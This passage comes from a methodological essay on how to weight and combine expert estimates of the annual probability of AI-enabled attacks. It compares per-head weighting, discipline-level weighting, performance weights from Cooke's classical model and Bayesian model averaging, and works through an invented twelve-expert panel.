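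Averaging node by node keeps the events independent and lets an organiser ask different people about different nodes, but the result may match nobody's view. In the running example, no one gives both a capability probability of 0.475 and a harm probability of 0.04. Murray and colleagues warn that experts who estimate narrow parts of an attack may each imagine it unfolding differently, so the combined estimates describe no coherent scenario. They therefore keep the same experts for every node and draw all values from one person at a time. This is safer when disciplines split, because the split itself can create a strong covariance between nodes.

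The logarithmic pool's result also depends on the stage at which the organiser applies it. Pooling the twelve final probabilities gives 1.3%, but pooling each node and multiplying gives 1.5%. An advantage of the linear pool is that combining the experts' full accounts and then reading off the probability of harm gives the same answer as averaging their final probabilities. Pennock and Wellman cite Christian Genest's proof that, among rules that respect unanimous agreement, only linear pools have this property.

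### Who gets invited

The main objection to counting every expert equally is that each discipline's weight then depends on how many of its experts are invited. An organiser who invites nine machine learning experts and three domain scientists gives machine learning 75% of the weight, perhaps only because machine learning experts were easier to find. Another objection, which David Keith made in 1996 against averaging experts' judgements, is that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that it is correct.

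The makeup of a panel also depends on which experts agree to take part. SaferAI describes its nine participants as a convenience sample, and they were about a fifth of the people it approached. If specialists in one field decline more often than those in another, their field gets less weight, even if nobody intended that. People can also drop out between rounds. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports on a two-round survey of 29 European experts on AI policy, whom the organisers recruited from different groups to capture different perspectives. Eight academics specialising in AI governance, law and ethics answered the first round, and six answered the second. Such losses can greatly change a small panel's estimate. If two of the three machine learning experts in the reversed panel left, the linear pool would fall from 0.83% to 0.39%.

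Defenders of equal weights can reply that the organiser should fix a recruitment rule before asking anyone for an estimate. The rule would state how many people to recruit from each discipline, what qualifies them, who replaces those who decline or drop out, and when to exclude an answer. An organiser who publishes this rule can't add sympathetic experts after seeing an unwelcome result, and outsiders can check whether the final panel matches it.

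This deals with manipulation after the fact, but it doesn't show that nine and three are the right numbers. An organiser who knows what the two fields tend to think can roughly predict what a panel will say and write the rule accordingly. Recruiting in proportion to each field's size would be more principled, but size depends on things like funding and demand for graduates, which have little to do with how much the field's members know about attacks. Setting the numbers deliberately, for example by requiring equal numbers from each discipline, in effect assigns weights to the disciplines. So per-head weighting avoids ranking the disciplines only if the panel's composition is already acceptable for some other reason. The organiser can show how much the result depends on the composition by also publishing the pooled figure for other plausible panels.

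### Whether discussion removes the split

If the experts came to agree during the discussion, their weights would no longer matter, but neither the Delphi method nor the IDEA protocol requires consensus. Saeri and colleagues distinguish genuine disagreement, which the rounds should reveal, from artificial disagreement, which arises when experts understand a definition differently or haven't thought an answer through. Their panel stayed anonymous to limit conformity and the influence of status. The IDEA protocol includes a discussion so that experts can clarify ambiguous wording, share evidence and test each other's reasoning. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* cites research by Hanea and colleagues (2016) in which discussion made answers more accurate. Researchers can measure accuracy only on questions with known answers, so it is less certain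 that discussion improves estimates about attacks that nobody has attempted.

Agreement after a discussion can mean different things, as the running example shows. Suppose the domain scientists accept the machine learning experts' figure for the capability, 0.6, and the machine learning experts accept the domain scientists' figure for harm given the capability, 0.01. All twelve experts then arrive at 0.6 × 0.01, or 0.6% a year. If the three domain scientists instead adopt the majority's figures for both nodes, all twelve arrive at 3%. The split has disappeared in both cases, but 0.6% is below the regulator's limit of 1% and 3% is above it. In the first case, the experts have learned from each other about the subjects they know least. In the second, the domain scientists have given up their estimate for the node they know best, which looks like conformity unless they heard a good argument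 for the change.

A minority is under more pressure to change its estimates. If the organiser shows the panel its median, the three domain scientists see 3% and learn that they are outliers, while the machine learning experts see their own answer confirmed. Anonymity hides who gave each answer, but panellists can still see which answer is more common. SaferAI's test of whether experts widen their ranges when they disagree with the group also depends on which discipline is larger, because the group's mean lies close to that discipline's estimates. A domain scientist who kept a narrow range would look overconfident in the original panel and reasonable in the reversed one, despite having the same knowledge in both.

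Small discussion groups don't remove this pressure. In its pilot study, SaferAI split participants into two groups because people in groups of more than five tend not to make full use of everyone's opinion. It also separated colleagues from the same organisation. In the running example, three mixed groups of four would each have three machine learning experts and one domain scientist. An organiser could instead let each discipline discuss the question separately first, then show everyone both disciplines' estimates and the reasons given for each node.

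Experts' reasons for revising their estimates help distinguish learning from conformity. If an expert says they had misread the question or had not known about a test result, their revision removes a disagreement that should never have been pooled. If an expert moves towards the majority without giving a reason, the second-round estimate may contain less information than the first, because it partly repeats what others had said. Organisers can keep both rounds of estimates, with each expert's discipline and reasons, and calculate a pooled figure for each round. If the pooled figure changes a lot while the written reasons stay the same, the first round is probably the better guide to what the experts know.

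## Weighting disciplines instead of individuals

If each discipline in the invented panel gets half of the total weight, each of the nine machine learning experts has a weight of 1/18 and each of the three domain scientists has a weight of 1/6. This lowers the linear pool from 2.3% under per-head weighting to 1.55%, and the logarithmic pool from 1.3% to 0.55%.

A domain scientist now counts for three times as much as a machine learning expert. The usual justification is that people with the same training share data, methods and blind spots, so nine colleagues are not nine independent sources.

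### Why colleagues make similar mistakes

In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu treat an expert's opinion as a weighted average of pieces of evidence, plus random error. In their model, two experts' opinions correlate more strongly if the experts weight the evidence similarly, as people with the same training may well do, or if the pieces of evidence correlate with each other. Suppose one machine learning expert looks only at a coding benchmark and another only at a reasoning benchmark. If AI models' scores on the two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.5 and neither expert makes random errors, the experts' opinions also have a correlation of 0.5.

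Studies of real experts have found high correlations between their answers. When thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its annual advertising pages, the average correlation between two people's forecasts was 0.60. Broomell and Budescu also cite figures of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. But these are mostly correlations between judgements, and accurate experts agree because they all come close to the truth. Weights should depend on the correlation between experts' errors, which is harder to measure because it requires knowing the right answers.

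### How many independent experts a discipline is worth

Suppose $n$ experts from one discipline estimate the same number. Their errors average zero and have the same variance $\sigma^2$, and any two experts' errors have a correlation of $r$. The variance of their average estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\Big[n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\,r\sigma^2\Big] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big[1+(n-1)r\Big]$$

The average of $m$ independent experts would have a variance of $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent experts:

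$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Broomell and Budescu credit this formula to Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), which deals mainly with errors that follow a joint normal distribution. As $n$ grows, $m$ approaches $1/r$. If $r$ is 0.5, even a thousand experts from one discipline are worth no more than two independent ones.

If the disciplines' errors are independent of each other, the weights that minimise the variance of the pooled estimate are proportional to the effective numbers. With $r = 0.5$, the nine machine learning experts in the running example count as 9/5 = 1.8 and the three domain scientists as 3/2 = 1.5. Machine learning therefore gets 1.8/3.3, or about 55% of the weight. The table shows the results for several values of $r$, using the example's invented estimates of 3% and 0.1%.

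| Correlation $r$ | Nine count as | Three count as | Machine learning's weight | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 3 | 75% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 2.5 | 67% | 2.0% | 0.98% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 55% | 1.7% | 0.65% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 1.55% | 0.55% |

Per-head weighting is thus the case where colleagues' errors are unrelated, and equal weight for each discipline is the case where colleagues all make the same error. Most of the change between the two happens at low correlations. With the logarithmic pool, a correlation of about 0.09 is enough to bring the result below the regulator's hypothetical limit of 1% a year. With the linear pool, the result stays above the limit at every correlation in the table.

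Correlation also makes the panel's composition less important. If the panel had three machine learning experts and nine domain scientists, and $r$ were 0.5, the linear pool would be 1.4% and the logarithmic pool 0.47%. Swapping the sizes of the two groups would no longer change the regulator's decision under either rule, as it did when every expert counted equally. The decision would instead depend on which rule the regulator used.

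The same formula can guide recruitment. With $r = 0.5$, a tenth machine learning expert would raise that discipline's effective number by only 0.02, and a fourth domain scientist would raise theirs by 0.1. The first expert from a third discipline whose errors were independent of the other two would add 1. According to Broomell and Budescu, Robin Hogarth similarly concluded in 1978 that a panel gains more from an expert who lowers its average correlation than from one who is merely the most accurate person available.

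### What the formula assumes

The calculation depends on experts' errors being less correlated between disciplines than within them. If the correlation is 0.5 within each discipline and 0.25 between them, machine learning's best weight rises from 55% to 58%. If the correlation is 0.5 everywhere, the best weight is 75%, the same as weighting every expert equally, because a second opinion from the same discipline then adds as much information as one from the other discipline. Correlation could be equal within and between disciplines if both took their views of AI-enabled attacks from the same few reports.

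The correlation may also differ between disciplines. Suppose it is 0.8 among the machine learning experts, who all follow the same benchmarks, and 0.2 among the domain scientists, who have worked in different institutions. The nine machine learning experts then count as 1.2 independent experts and the three domain scientists as 2.1, so the smaller group deserves more weight, and the linear pool falls to 1.15%.

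Equal variances are also a strong assumption. An error of one percentage point is small for an expert who says 3% but very large for one who says 0.1%, so errors are more likely to be similar in size in log odds than in probabilities. In that case the derivation supports averaging log odds, and 0.65% is a better answer than 1.7%. The formula also requires a finite variance. Probabilities meet this condition because they lie between 0 and 1, but estimates of the number of attackers or the damage may not. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that the errors in experts' forecasts of quantities appear to have very fat tails, with extreme errors so common that averages may never converge.

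Nobody has measured $r$ for AI-enabled attacks, but researchers have measured it in other subjects. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, recorded whether each expert's median was above or below the true value and calculated how strongly these results correlated between experts. The average correlation was 0.55 in a panel of eight experts on how material disperses in the atmosphere, and 0.32 among five investment managers who estimated Dutch office rents. Under the formula, the eight experts are equivalent to roughly 1.6 independent experts, and the five managers to roughly 2.2.

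Kallen and Cooke rejected independence at the 5% level in 12 of the 26 panels they tested. They tended to find dependence in the panels with the most test questions, so they may have missed it in panels with few. Wilson (2017) later analysed a larger collection of studies in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts* and found that where experts' judgements correlated, methods that allowed for the correlation produced better forecasts. Discipline-level weighting needs errors to correlate less between disciplines than within them, but neither study shows whether they do.

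### Weighting experts by test results

An organiser could avoid guessing at correlations by testing the experts. In Roger Cooke's classical model, experts answer test questions from their field along with the questions of interest. The organiser knows the answers to the test questions, or will soon, but the experts do not. Their results on the test questions determine their weights.

For each test question, an expert gives the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the unknown quantity. If the expert is well calibrated, the true values should fall into the four resulting intervals with probabilities $p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)$. Let $s_k$ be the share of the $N$ true values that actually fall into interval $k$. The calibration score $C$, as *Appendix 1. Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* defines it, is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this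 badly by chance:

$$C = P\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N \sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}\right)$$

Here $\chi^2_3$ is a random variable with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score falls steeply as more true values land outside the expert's 5–95% range. Suppose an expert answers ten questions, with the true values outside the range split evenly above and below it, and those inside split evenly around the median. The score is 0.83 with two true values outside the range, 0.10 with four, and 0.002 with six.

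An expert could do well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so there is also an information score. It compares the expert's distribution for each question, $f_i$, with a flat background distribution, $g_i$:

$$\text{Inf} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \int f_i(x)\,\ln\frac{f_i(x)}{g_i(x)}\,dx$$

Doubling the information score corresponds roughly to halving the width of the ranges. An expert's weight in the linear pool is proportional to $C \times \text{Inf}$ if the calibration score $C$ is at least a cut-off $\alpha$, and zero otherwise. If one expert has a calibration score of 0.83 and an information score of 1.0, and another has 0.10 and 1.5, the first gets 85% of their joint weight. Calibration usually affects the weights more than information does. According to Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, information scores in a panel typically differ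 by less than a factor of three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude.

The analyst can choose the cut-off that gives the pooled distribution the best combined score on the test questions. This often leaves only one or two experts with any weight. On a divided panel, they may come from the same discipline, and the number of experts invited from each discipline would still affect the result. If all twelve experts in the running example were equally skilled and luck decided the top score, a machine learning expert would come first three times in four. An organiser who wants to avoid this can use performance weights within each discipline and set the disciplines' shares separately.

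### Whether performance weights do better

Cooke reports that performance weighting beat equal weighting in 53 of 58 studies when both were scored on the questions used to set the weights. This is a weak test because the weights were chosen to suit those answers. A proper comparison needs new questions, but researchers rarely learn the answers to the questions of real interest, so they leave some test questions out when setting the weights and use those for the comparison.

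Early comparisons of this kind had mixed results. Robert Clemen set aside one question at a time and found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they extended the analysis to 40. Colson and Cooke argue in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017) that setting aside one question at a time is biased against performance weights. In their example, two experts put the probability of heads at 0.8 and 0.2. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts deserve equal weights, and the pooled probability of heads is 0.5. Setting aside one tail gives the first expert four times the second's weight, which lowers the pooled probability of the missing tail to 0.32.

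Colson and Cooke instead used 80% of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to compare the methods, repeating this for every possible division. Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42. The advantage came from narrower ranges. The average calibration score on the held-out questions was slightly worse with performance weights, at 0.43 compared with 0.54.

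This evidence is less decisive than 42 out of 49 suggests. Cooke developed the method and helped write both of the largest comparisons, which measure success with the same scores that set the weights. A different measure does give the method some support. Colson and Cooke report an analysis in which the performance-weighted median was closer to the true value than the equally weighted median in 74% of predictions. The weights can also be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues found that eight experts received weight in at least one division of the questions. For seven of them, the weight swung between zero and one depending on which questions were set aside.

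Critics have also asked whether differences in experts' scores reflect anything more than luck. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling each panel's answers among its members a thousand times. If the differences were luck, the real panel's average calibration score should exceed 95% of the shuffled ones in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Experts therefore seem to differ in skill on most panels, though the researchers estimate that luck could explain the differences on about a fifth of them.

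These results support testing experts rather than trusting their reputations. About three quarters of the 530 experts in the 49 studies failed the calibration test at the 5% level, and Cooke writes in Resources that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status. But Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call the method "fairly demanding". Cooke and colleagues also acknowledge that skill on the test questions may not carry over to the questions of real interest. This is a particular worry for AI-enabled attacks, because the questions of interest, unlike the test questions, concern things that have not happened.

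### Test questions that are fair to both disciplines

Organisers have found test questions for related subjects. *Appendix 1. Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* lists a panel on the human effects of bioterror agents, with 12 experts and 12 test questions, and others on terrorism and political violence. But none of those panels required a comparison between machine learning experts and domain scientists. Test questions about benchmark results would favour the machine learning experts, and questions about past outbreaks or breaches would favour the domain scientists.

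A biologist who knows little about benchmarks can keep a good calibration score by giving wide ranges, losing only some of the information score. But many experts give ranges that are too narrow even in their own field, so the organiser can't count on them to give wide enough ranges on unfamiliar questions.

Using equal numbers of questions from each field rewards people for knowing a little about both, and it could give a low weight to a specialist whose knowledge is vital for one node. Calculating a separate score for each field's questions is more informative. This needs about twice as many questions, since Cooke says that ten reveal only large differences between experts.

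The best questions would require both kinds of knowledge, as the target questions do. An organiser might ask how much access to a particular AI model improved novices' scores in a harmless laboratory exercise, or how many of a model's attempts on a simulated network succeeded after defenders added a specific protection. These questions work only if the results exist but the experts have not seen them. Cooke and colleagues recommend looking for measurements that have not yet been published and including a domain expert on the team that writes the questions. For a mixed panel, the team would need a domain expert from each discipline. It could then drop any question that experts could answer just by knowing one field's vocabulary.

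### Different weights for different nodes

A discipline doesn't need the same weight throughout a risk model. In the running example, the organiser could take the capability node entirely from the machine learning experts and the harm node entirely from the domain scientists:

$$0.6 \times 0.01 = 0.006 = 0.6\%$$

This figure is well below the linear pools and below the regulator's limit of 1%. In this invented example, it is low because one of its two factors comes from the domain scientists, who give the lower estimate for both nodes. If the disciplines answered each other's questions instead of the ones they know most about, the result would be almost the same, at 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%. The match between disciplines and questions is therefore a weak reason to treat the figure as the best available.

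A less extreme scheme could give each discipline 80% of the weight on its own node and 20% on the other. The pooled probabilities would then be 0.5 for capability and 0.018 for harm, and their product is 0.9%. Equal weights on both nodes would give 0.35 × 0.03, or 1.05%. The regulator's decision would therefore depend on how much special knowledge the organiser believed each discipline had.

Choosing weights by node is sound if each question falls mainly within one field and both disciplines have the same AI system in mind. Jackson and colleagues discuss Bayesian networks, risk models that specify how the probability of each node depends on earlier ones. Such a network can represent an attack whose later stages can succeed only if the earlier ones do, but it cannot ensure that an expert estimating the probability of a later stage has correctly understood the earlier ones.

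This matters most if the domain scientists picture a weaker AI system than the machine learning experts do. Suppose the machine learning experts' probability of 0.6 consists of a 0.3 chance of a system that only just has the necessary capability and a 0.3 chance of a much stronger one. The domain scientists have only the weaker system in mind when they give 0.01 for the harm, and would give 0.05 for the stronger one. The correct combination is

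$$0.3 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.05 = 0.018$$

The annual probability is then 1.8%, which is above the limit and three times the figure from multiplying the two original answers. Neither discipline has made an error in its own field. The domain scientists in the example are especially likely to have this problem because they give the capability a probability of only 0.1, and people asked to imagine an event they consider unlikely may well imagine its mildest form.

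Domain scientists can also overestimate the harm. If attackers have a powerful AI system, defenders probably do too, so an estimate that assumes new tools for attackers but today's defences will be too high.

Organisers can reduce both problems by describing the AI system in the harm question, including the tasks it can complete, who has access to it and what defenders can do with it. They can ask for an estimate at several levels of capability, as SaferAI did in its ransomware study. A machine learning expert could also explain the system to the domain scientists before they answer. Asking everyone about every node takes more work, but it helps organisers see whether the disciplines are assuming the same system. If a machine learning expert's estimate of the harm is five times the domain scientists', organisers can ask which system each of them had in mind.

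In the classical model, an analyst can vary an expert's weight by question, replacing their average information score with their score for the question at hand. An expert who gives a wide range for one node then has less influence there, and the organiser doesn't have to decide which discipline each node belongs to. But this works only if experts know when a question is outside their expertise, and Cooke has only anecdotal evidence that training in probability helps them recognise this.

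### Who draws the boundaries

When disciplines are given weights, the result depends on how the organiser divides people into disciplines. In the running example, splitting the domain scientists into two disciplines, such as laboratory biology and biosecurity policy, and giving all three disciplines equal weight would lower the linear pool from 1.55% to 1.07%. Splitting the machine learning experts into safety researchers and engineers instead would raise it to 2.03%. Both divisions are easy to defend, so an organiser could choose the one that gives the answer they prefer.

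The argument from correlated errors implies grouping people who are likely to make the same mistakes. Two biologists who trained in the same tradition belong together, while a biologist and a policy specialist who rely on different evidence may not, even if both call themselves biosecurity experts. Organisers could check their groupings with test questions, but estimating correlations reliably takes many questions, and few organisers will have enough. They can more realistically publish their groupings before collecting estimates and show how the result would change under other plausible groupings.

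Experts with both kinds of skill are hard to assign to a discipline. Suppose a thirteenth expert who knows both fields joins the invented panel and estimates 1%. If that person formed a third discipline with an equal share, one individual would have a third of the weight, and the linear pool would be 1.4%. If they counted as half a member of each existing discipline, they would have about 10% of the weight, and the pool would be 1.6%. The case for the smaller share is that they have read what both groups have read and may repeat both groups' errors. But they may also be the only person on the panel who can judge both nodes well, and a weight based only on correlation does not reflect this. Weights that vary by node work better for such experts, who can then count as full members of the relevant discipline on each node. These experts are also well placed to check whether both disciplines are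 picturing the same AI system.

Another objection is that equal shares give a small group too much weight. If one of the three domain scientists said 30% instead of 0.1%, the linear pool would rise to 6.5% under equal shares and 4.8% under per-head weighting. A lone domain scientist would have half the weight. Equal shares are exactly right only if colleagues' errors are identical, in which case a second domain scientist would add no information. If colleagues' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a lone domain scientist should get about 36% of the weight, because nine machine learning experts count as only 1.8 independent experts. Per-head weighting would give that scientist just 10%, but an organiser who wants to give a discipline half the weight should recruit more than one of its members.

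A poorly informed group is a bigger problem than a small one. If the domain scientists' errors had twice the variance of the machine learning experts', and the correlation within each discipline were 0.5, the best weight for machine learning would rise from 55% to 71% and the linear pool from 1.7% to 2.1%. If the machine learning experts had the larger errors, their weight would fall to 38% and the pool to 1.2%. Using equal shares therefore assumes that the disciplines are about equally well informed, which the disciplines' records on other questions could support or undermine. It also gives organisers a reason to be strict about which disciplines they include, because an extra group that knows little about any node would take a full share of the weight from better-informed groups.

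## Treating the split as uncertainty about which model is right

Neither per-head nor discipline-level weighting reflects why the experts disagree. A third approach assumes that each discipline's figures follow from a causal account, a view of which steps lead to the harm and what usually stops them. In the running example (all figures are invented), the machine learning experts might believe that attackers mostly lack knowledge and that AI will soon supply it. The domain scientists might believe that attackers mostly lack practical skill and organisation, which AI does little to change. The annual probability of an attack is 3% on the first account and 0.1% on the second. The organiser weights each account by how likely it is to be right, instead of weighting the experts who hold it.

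If we treat the split as uncertainty about which model is right, the number of experts who support a model doesn't by itself affect its weight, but a new test result can, even if only one person knows about it.

### Separating the accounts from their supporters

Engineers who estimate earthquake hazards have worked this way for decades. They often can't tell which of several models is right, because fully checking them would take thousands of years of data and historical records usually cover only a few centuries. So they arrange the models as branches of a "logic tree", give each branch a weight, and average the results. Zanetti, Chiffi and Petrini (2023), in *Philosophical aspects of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA)*, describe influential US guidelines from 1997 in which proponents build the models, evaluators judge how credible each model is, and a team combines the judgements.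 A scientist can be the proponent of one model and an evaluator of others.

Morgan's *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* describes another precedent from health research, a 1994 work by John Evans and colleagues on the cancer risk from low doses of formaldehyde. Experts disagreed about how the body processes the chemical and how it causes cancer, so the researchers asked them to judge the relative likelihood of alternative biological models.

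An organiser could likewise ask all twelve experts in the running example to judge both accounts. Suppose each machine learning expert gives the machine learning account a 70% chance of being right and each domain scientist gives it 20%. The average is 57.5% if every expert counts equally and 45% if each discipline does, which leads to annual probabilities of 1.8% and 1.4%. The makeup of the panel still matters, but less than before, when the same two weightings gave 2.3% and 1.55%. The gap is narrower because the experts on each side allow that the other side may be right.

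This works only if 3% and 0.1% are each conditional on the expert's own account being correct. A machine learning expert who is 70% sure of that account should give an overall probability of about 2.1%. If the expert's 3% already included that doubt, the organiser would be counting it twice. The organiser therefore needs to ask each expert how likely the attack is if their account is right, and how likely the account is to be right.

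### Bayesian model averaging

The standard way to combine rival models is Bayesian model averaging. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, give the general formula. For the probability of harm $H$, given evidence $y$ and models $M_1, \dots, M_K$, it is

$$P(H \mid y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} P(H \mid M_k, y)\,P(M_k \mid y)$$

The weight of each model is the probability that it is the right one, given the evidence. It comes from Bayes' theorem:

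$$P(M_k \mid y) = \frac{P(y \mid M_k)\,P(M_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} P(y \mid M_j)\,P(M_j)}$$

Here $P(M_k)$ is the weight on model $k$ before the evidence, and $P(y \mid M_k)$ is how probable the evidence was if model $k$ is right. As *Forecast combinations* (2022) points out, the result is a form of linear pool. With equal weights on the two models, the combined estimate is 0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 0.1% = 1.55%, the same as when the linear pool weights the disciplines equally. But the organiser now has a reason to choose the linear pool over the logarithmic one, because averaging probabilities is correct when exactly one of the models is right.

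The approaches diverge when new evidence arrives. Suppose researchers test whether novices with an AI model do better in a harmless laboratory exercise than novices without one, and find little difference. In this invented case, the finding had a probability of 0.2 under the machine learning account and 0.8 under the domain account. *Bayesian Model Averaging of Chain Event Graphs for Robust Explanatory Modelling* (2022) gives the update in its simplest form, in which the new odds between two models are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of these probabilities:

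$$\frac{P(M_{\text{ML}} \mid y)}{P(M_{\text{domain}} \mid y)} = \frac{0.2}{0.8} \times \frac{0.5}{0.5} = \frac{1}{4}$$

The machine learning account's weight falls to 20%, and the estimate becomes

$$0.2 \times 0.03 + 0.8 \times 0.001 = 0.0068 = 0.68\%$$

This is below the regulator's hypothetical limit of 1% a year, even though nobody has joined or left the panel and neither account's figure has changed. With fixed weights for the disciplines, the pooled estimate would have stayed at 1.55% until some experts revised their estimates.

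If the test had instead shown a large difference, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the estimate would have risen to 2.42%. The two results were equally likely before the test, so the expected estimate after it was 1.55%, the average of 0.68% and 2.42%. The organiser could expect the test to move the estimate, but not in any particular direction.

The example assumes that the finding affects only the weights. But a disappointing result might also persuade the machine learning experts to lower their 3%. The organiser would then have to update the weights and ask those experts for a new conditional figure.

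### Risk over many years

Keeping the accounts separate also changes the long-run risk. Assume that the annual probability is constant within each account and that, given the account, what happens in one year doesn't affect the next. With equal weights, the chance of at least one attack in 50 years is

$$0.5\,(1-0.97^{50}) + 0.5\,(1-0.999^{50}) \approx 0.5 \times 0.782 + 0.5 \times 0.049 \approx 41.5\%$$

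An analyst who first averaged the accounts and then compounded 1.55% a year would get

$$1 - 0.9845^{50} \approx 54\%$$

The difference is small at first and grows with time.

| Period | Accounts kept separate | 1.55% compounded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.55% | 1.55% |
| 10 years | 13.6% | 14.5% |
| 50 years | 41.5% | 54.2% |

Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva explain a similar point with biased coins in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*. One boy has two coins that land heads with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, and another has three, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. If someone picks a boy at random and then one of his coins, the probability of heads is 0.54. If they pick a boy and coin again before every toss, about 54% of tosses will be heads in the long run. But if they keep tossing the same coin, the long-run share will be 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%, depending on the coin.

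Whichever account is right stays right from year to year. If it is the domain account, 50 years will probably pass without an attack. Compounding 1.55% amounts to choosing an account afresh each year. It also ignores that each year without an attack is slight evidence for the domain account.

Both calculations give an expected 0.775 years with an attack out of 50. Keeping the accounts separate concentrates the attacks in the case where the machine learning account is right. The chance of two or more years with an attack is therefore 22%, compared with 18% from compounding the average, even though the chance of at least one is lower. A planner who compounded the average would underestimate the need to prepare for repeated attacks.

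A constant annual risk is a strong assumption because it treats the capability as if it had a fresh chance of existing each year. If the capability either existed throughout the 50 years or never appeared, the same reasoning would apply within each account. The machine learning account would give 0.6 × (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), or 55%, the domain account would give 4%, and their average would be 30%. More plausibly, a capability that is missing today could appear later, and defences could improve. A real 50-year estimate would need to account for how each node's probability changes over time, so the 41.5% mainly illustrates the effect of keeping the accounts apart.

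### Accounts that nobody on the panel holds

A panel with two camps may have more than two possible accounts. The disciplines disagree about both nodes, how likely the capability is and how likely harm is given the capability, and a discipline could be right about one and wrong about the other. Pairing each estimate for the first node with each estimate for the second gives four accounts.

| Capability exists | Harm given the capability | Annual probability | Who holds this account |
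|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 3% | Machine learning experts |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.6% | Nobody |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.5% | Nobody |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1% | Domain scientists |

The second account, in which AI advances quickly but attackers still mostly fail, is coherent and takes each figure from the discipline with more expertise on it. It has no defender on the panel only because the organiser didn't find an expert who holds both views.

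If all four accounts have equal weight, the estimate is 1.05%, compared with 1.55% for the original two. The estimate falls from 1.55% to 0.55% as the combined weight of the two new accounts rises from zero to 100%, and it drops below the regulator's limit once that weight exceeds 55%.

The number of accounts also affects what the organiser learns from evidence. Suppose a test proves that the capability exists, which the machine learning account gave a probability of 0.6 and the domain account 0.1. With only those two accounts, the machine learning account's weight rises from one half to six sevenths. This also gives more weight to the machine learning experts' view of what attackers would do with the capability, so the estimate becomes 4.4%. With four equally weighted accounts, the test provides no evidence about attackers, and the estimate becomes 3%. The organiser therefore has to decide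 whether being right about AI makes someone more likely to be right about attacks. It might if the machine learning experts foresaw the capability because they understood how people use AI models, but it probably doesn't if they only followed benchmark scores more closely.

Regulators have combined separate judgements in this way for pesticides. In *Cumulative dietary risk characterisation of pesticides that have chronic effects*, a European assessment of pesticides that affect the thyroid, one group of experts judged the uncertainties about people's exposure and another judged those about the chemicals' toxicity, because each expert specialised in only one of these. A simulation then combined the two groups' distributions. The assessors considered this more reliable than asking everyone for a single overall judgement. Using the same method for AI-enabled attacks requires experts from both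 disciplines to have the same AI system in mind.

### Using several risk models

Two modellers may disagree about the structure of a model as well as the numbers to assign to shared nodes. One may represent an attack as a fixed chain of steps, while the other includes defenders who respond along the way. Jackson and colleagues report on a workshop where a consensus was emerging that the field should expect, and welcome, the need for several risk models.

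Different questions call for different models. A regulator who wants to know whether a system has crossed a risk threshold needs a model that gives clear results near the threshold, and may need cautious, upper-bound assumptions. Someone choosing between safeguards needs a model that shows how each safeguard would interrupt an attack, and rough estimates may be enough.

The other reason is that comparing and averaging models with different assumptions may be the most defensible way to deal with deep uncertainty. Jackson and colleagues point to climate science and infectious disease research, where researchers use Bayesian model averaging. In weather forecasting, this method has produced well-calibrated probabilities and narrower ranges than the raw collection of forecasts. But weather forecasters soon find out whether they were right and can adjust the weights, so their success is weak evidence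 that averaging would work as well for attacks.

Jackson and colleagues also argue that estimates deserve more confidence if models with different assumptions give similar results, and that if the results diverge, modellers can find out which assumptions matter most. Agreement is weaker evidence if the models share a source of error, such as a misleading benchmark. Bayesian model averaging doesn't correct for this, because its weights don't account for correlations between the models' forecasts, as *Forecast combinations* notes.

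Models that disagree about the level of risk may still rank safeguards in the same order. In the running example, suppose one safeguard halves the probability of harm given the capability, and another cuts the probability of the capability by a quarter. The first lowers the annual probability of harm from 3% to 1.5% on the machine learning account and from 0.1% to 0.05% on the domain account. Both reductions are larger than the second safeguard would achieve, so a developer could choose between the two without settling the disagreement. The questions that Jackson and colleagues leave open include how to combine models' outputs systematically and how to explain the uncertainty when they diverge.

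### If the true account is missing

Averaging models with the law of total probability requires that exactly one of the listed models be right. In *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, Bommer and Scherbaum doubt that logic trees for earthquakes meet this requirement in practice. Two accounts of AI-enabled attacks are even less likely to cover every possibility.

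Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, replies that the objection matters only to someone who treats the branches as "true" models. On his view, as Zanetti and colleagues describe it, a weight is the probability that a model is the one that should be used. This makes the weights coherent but changes what the weighted average means. If even the best available account is badly wrong, multiplying its 3% estimate by the probability that it is the best doesn't give the probability of an attack.

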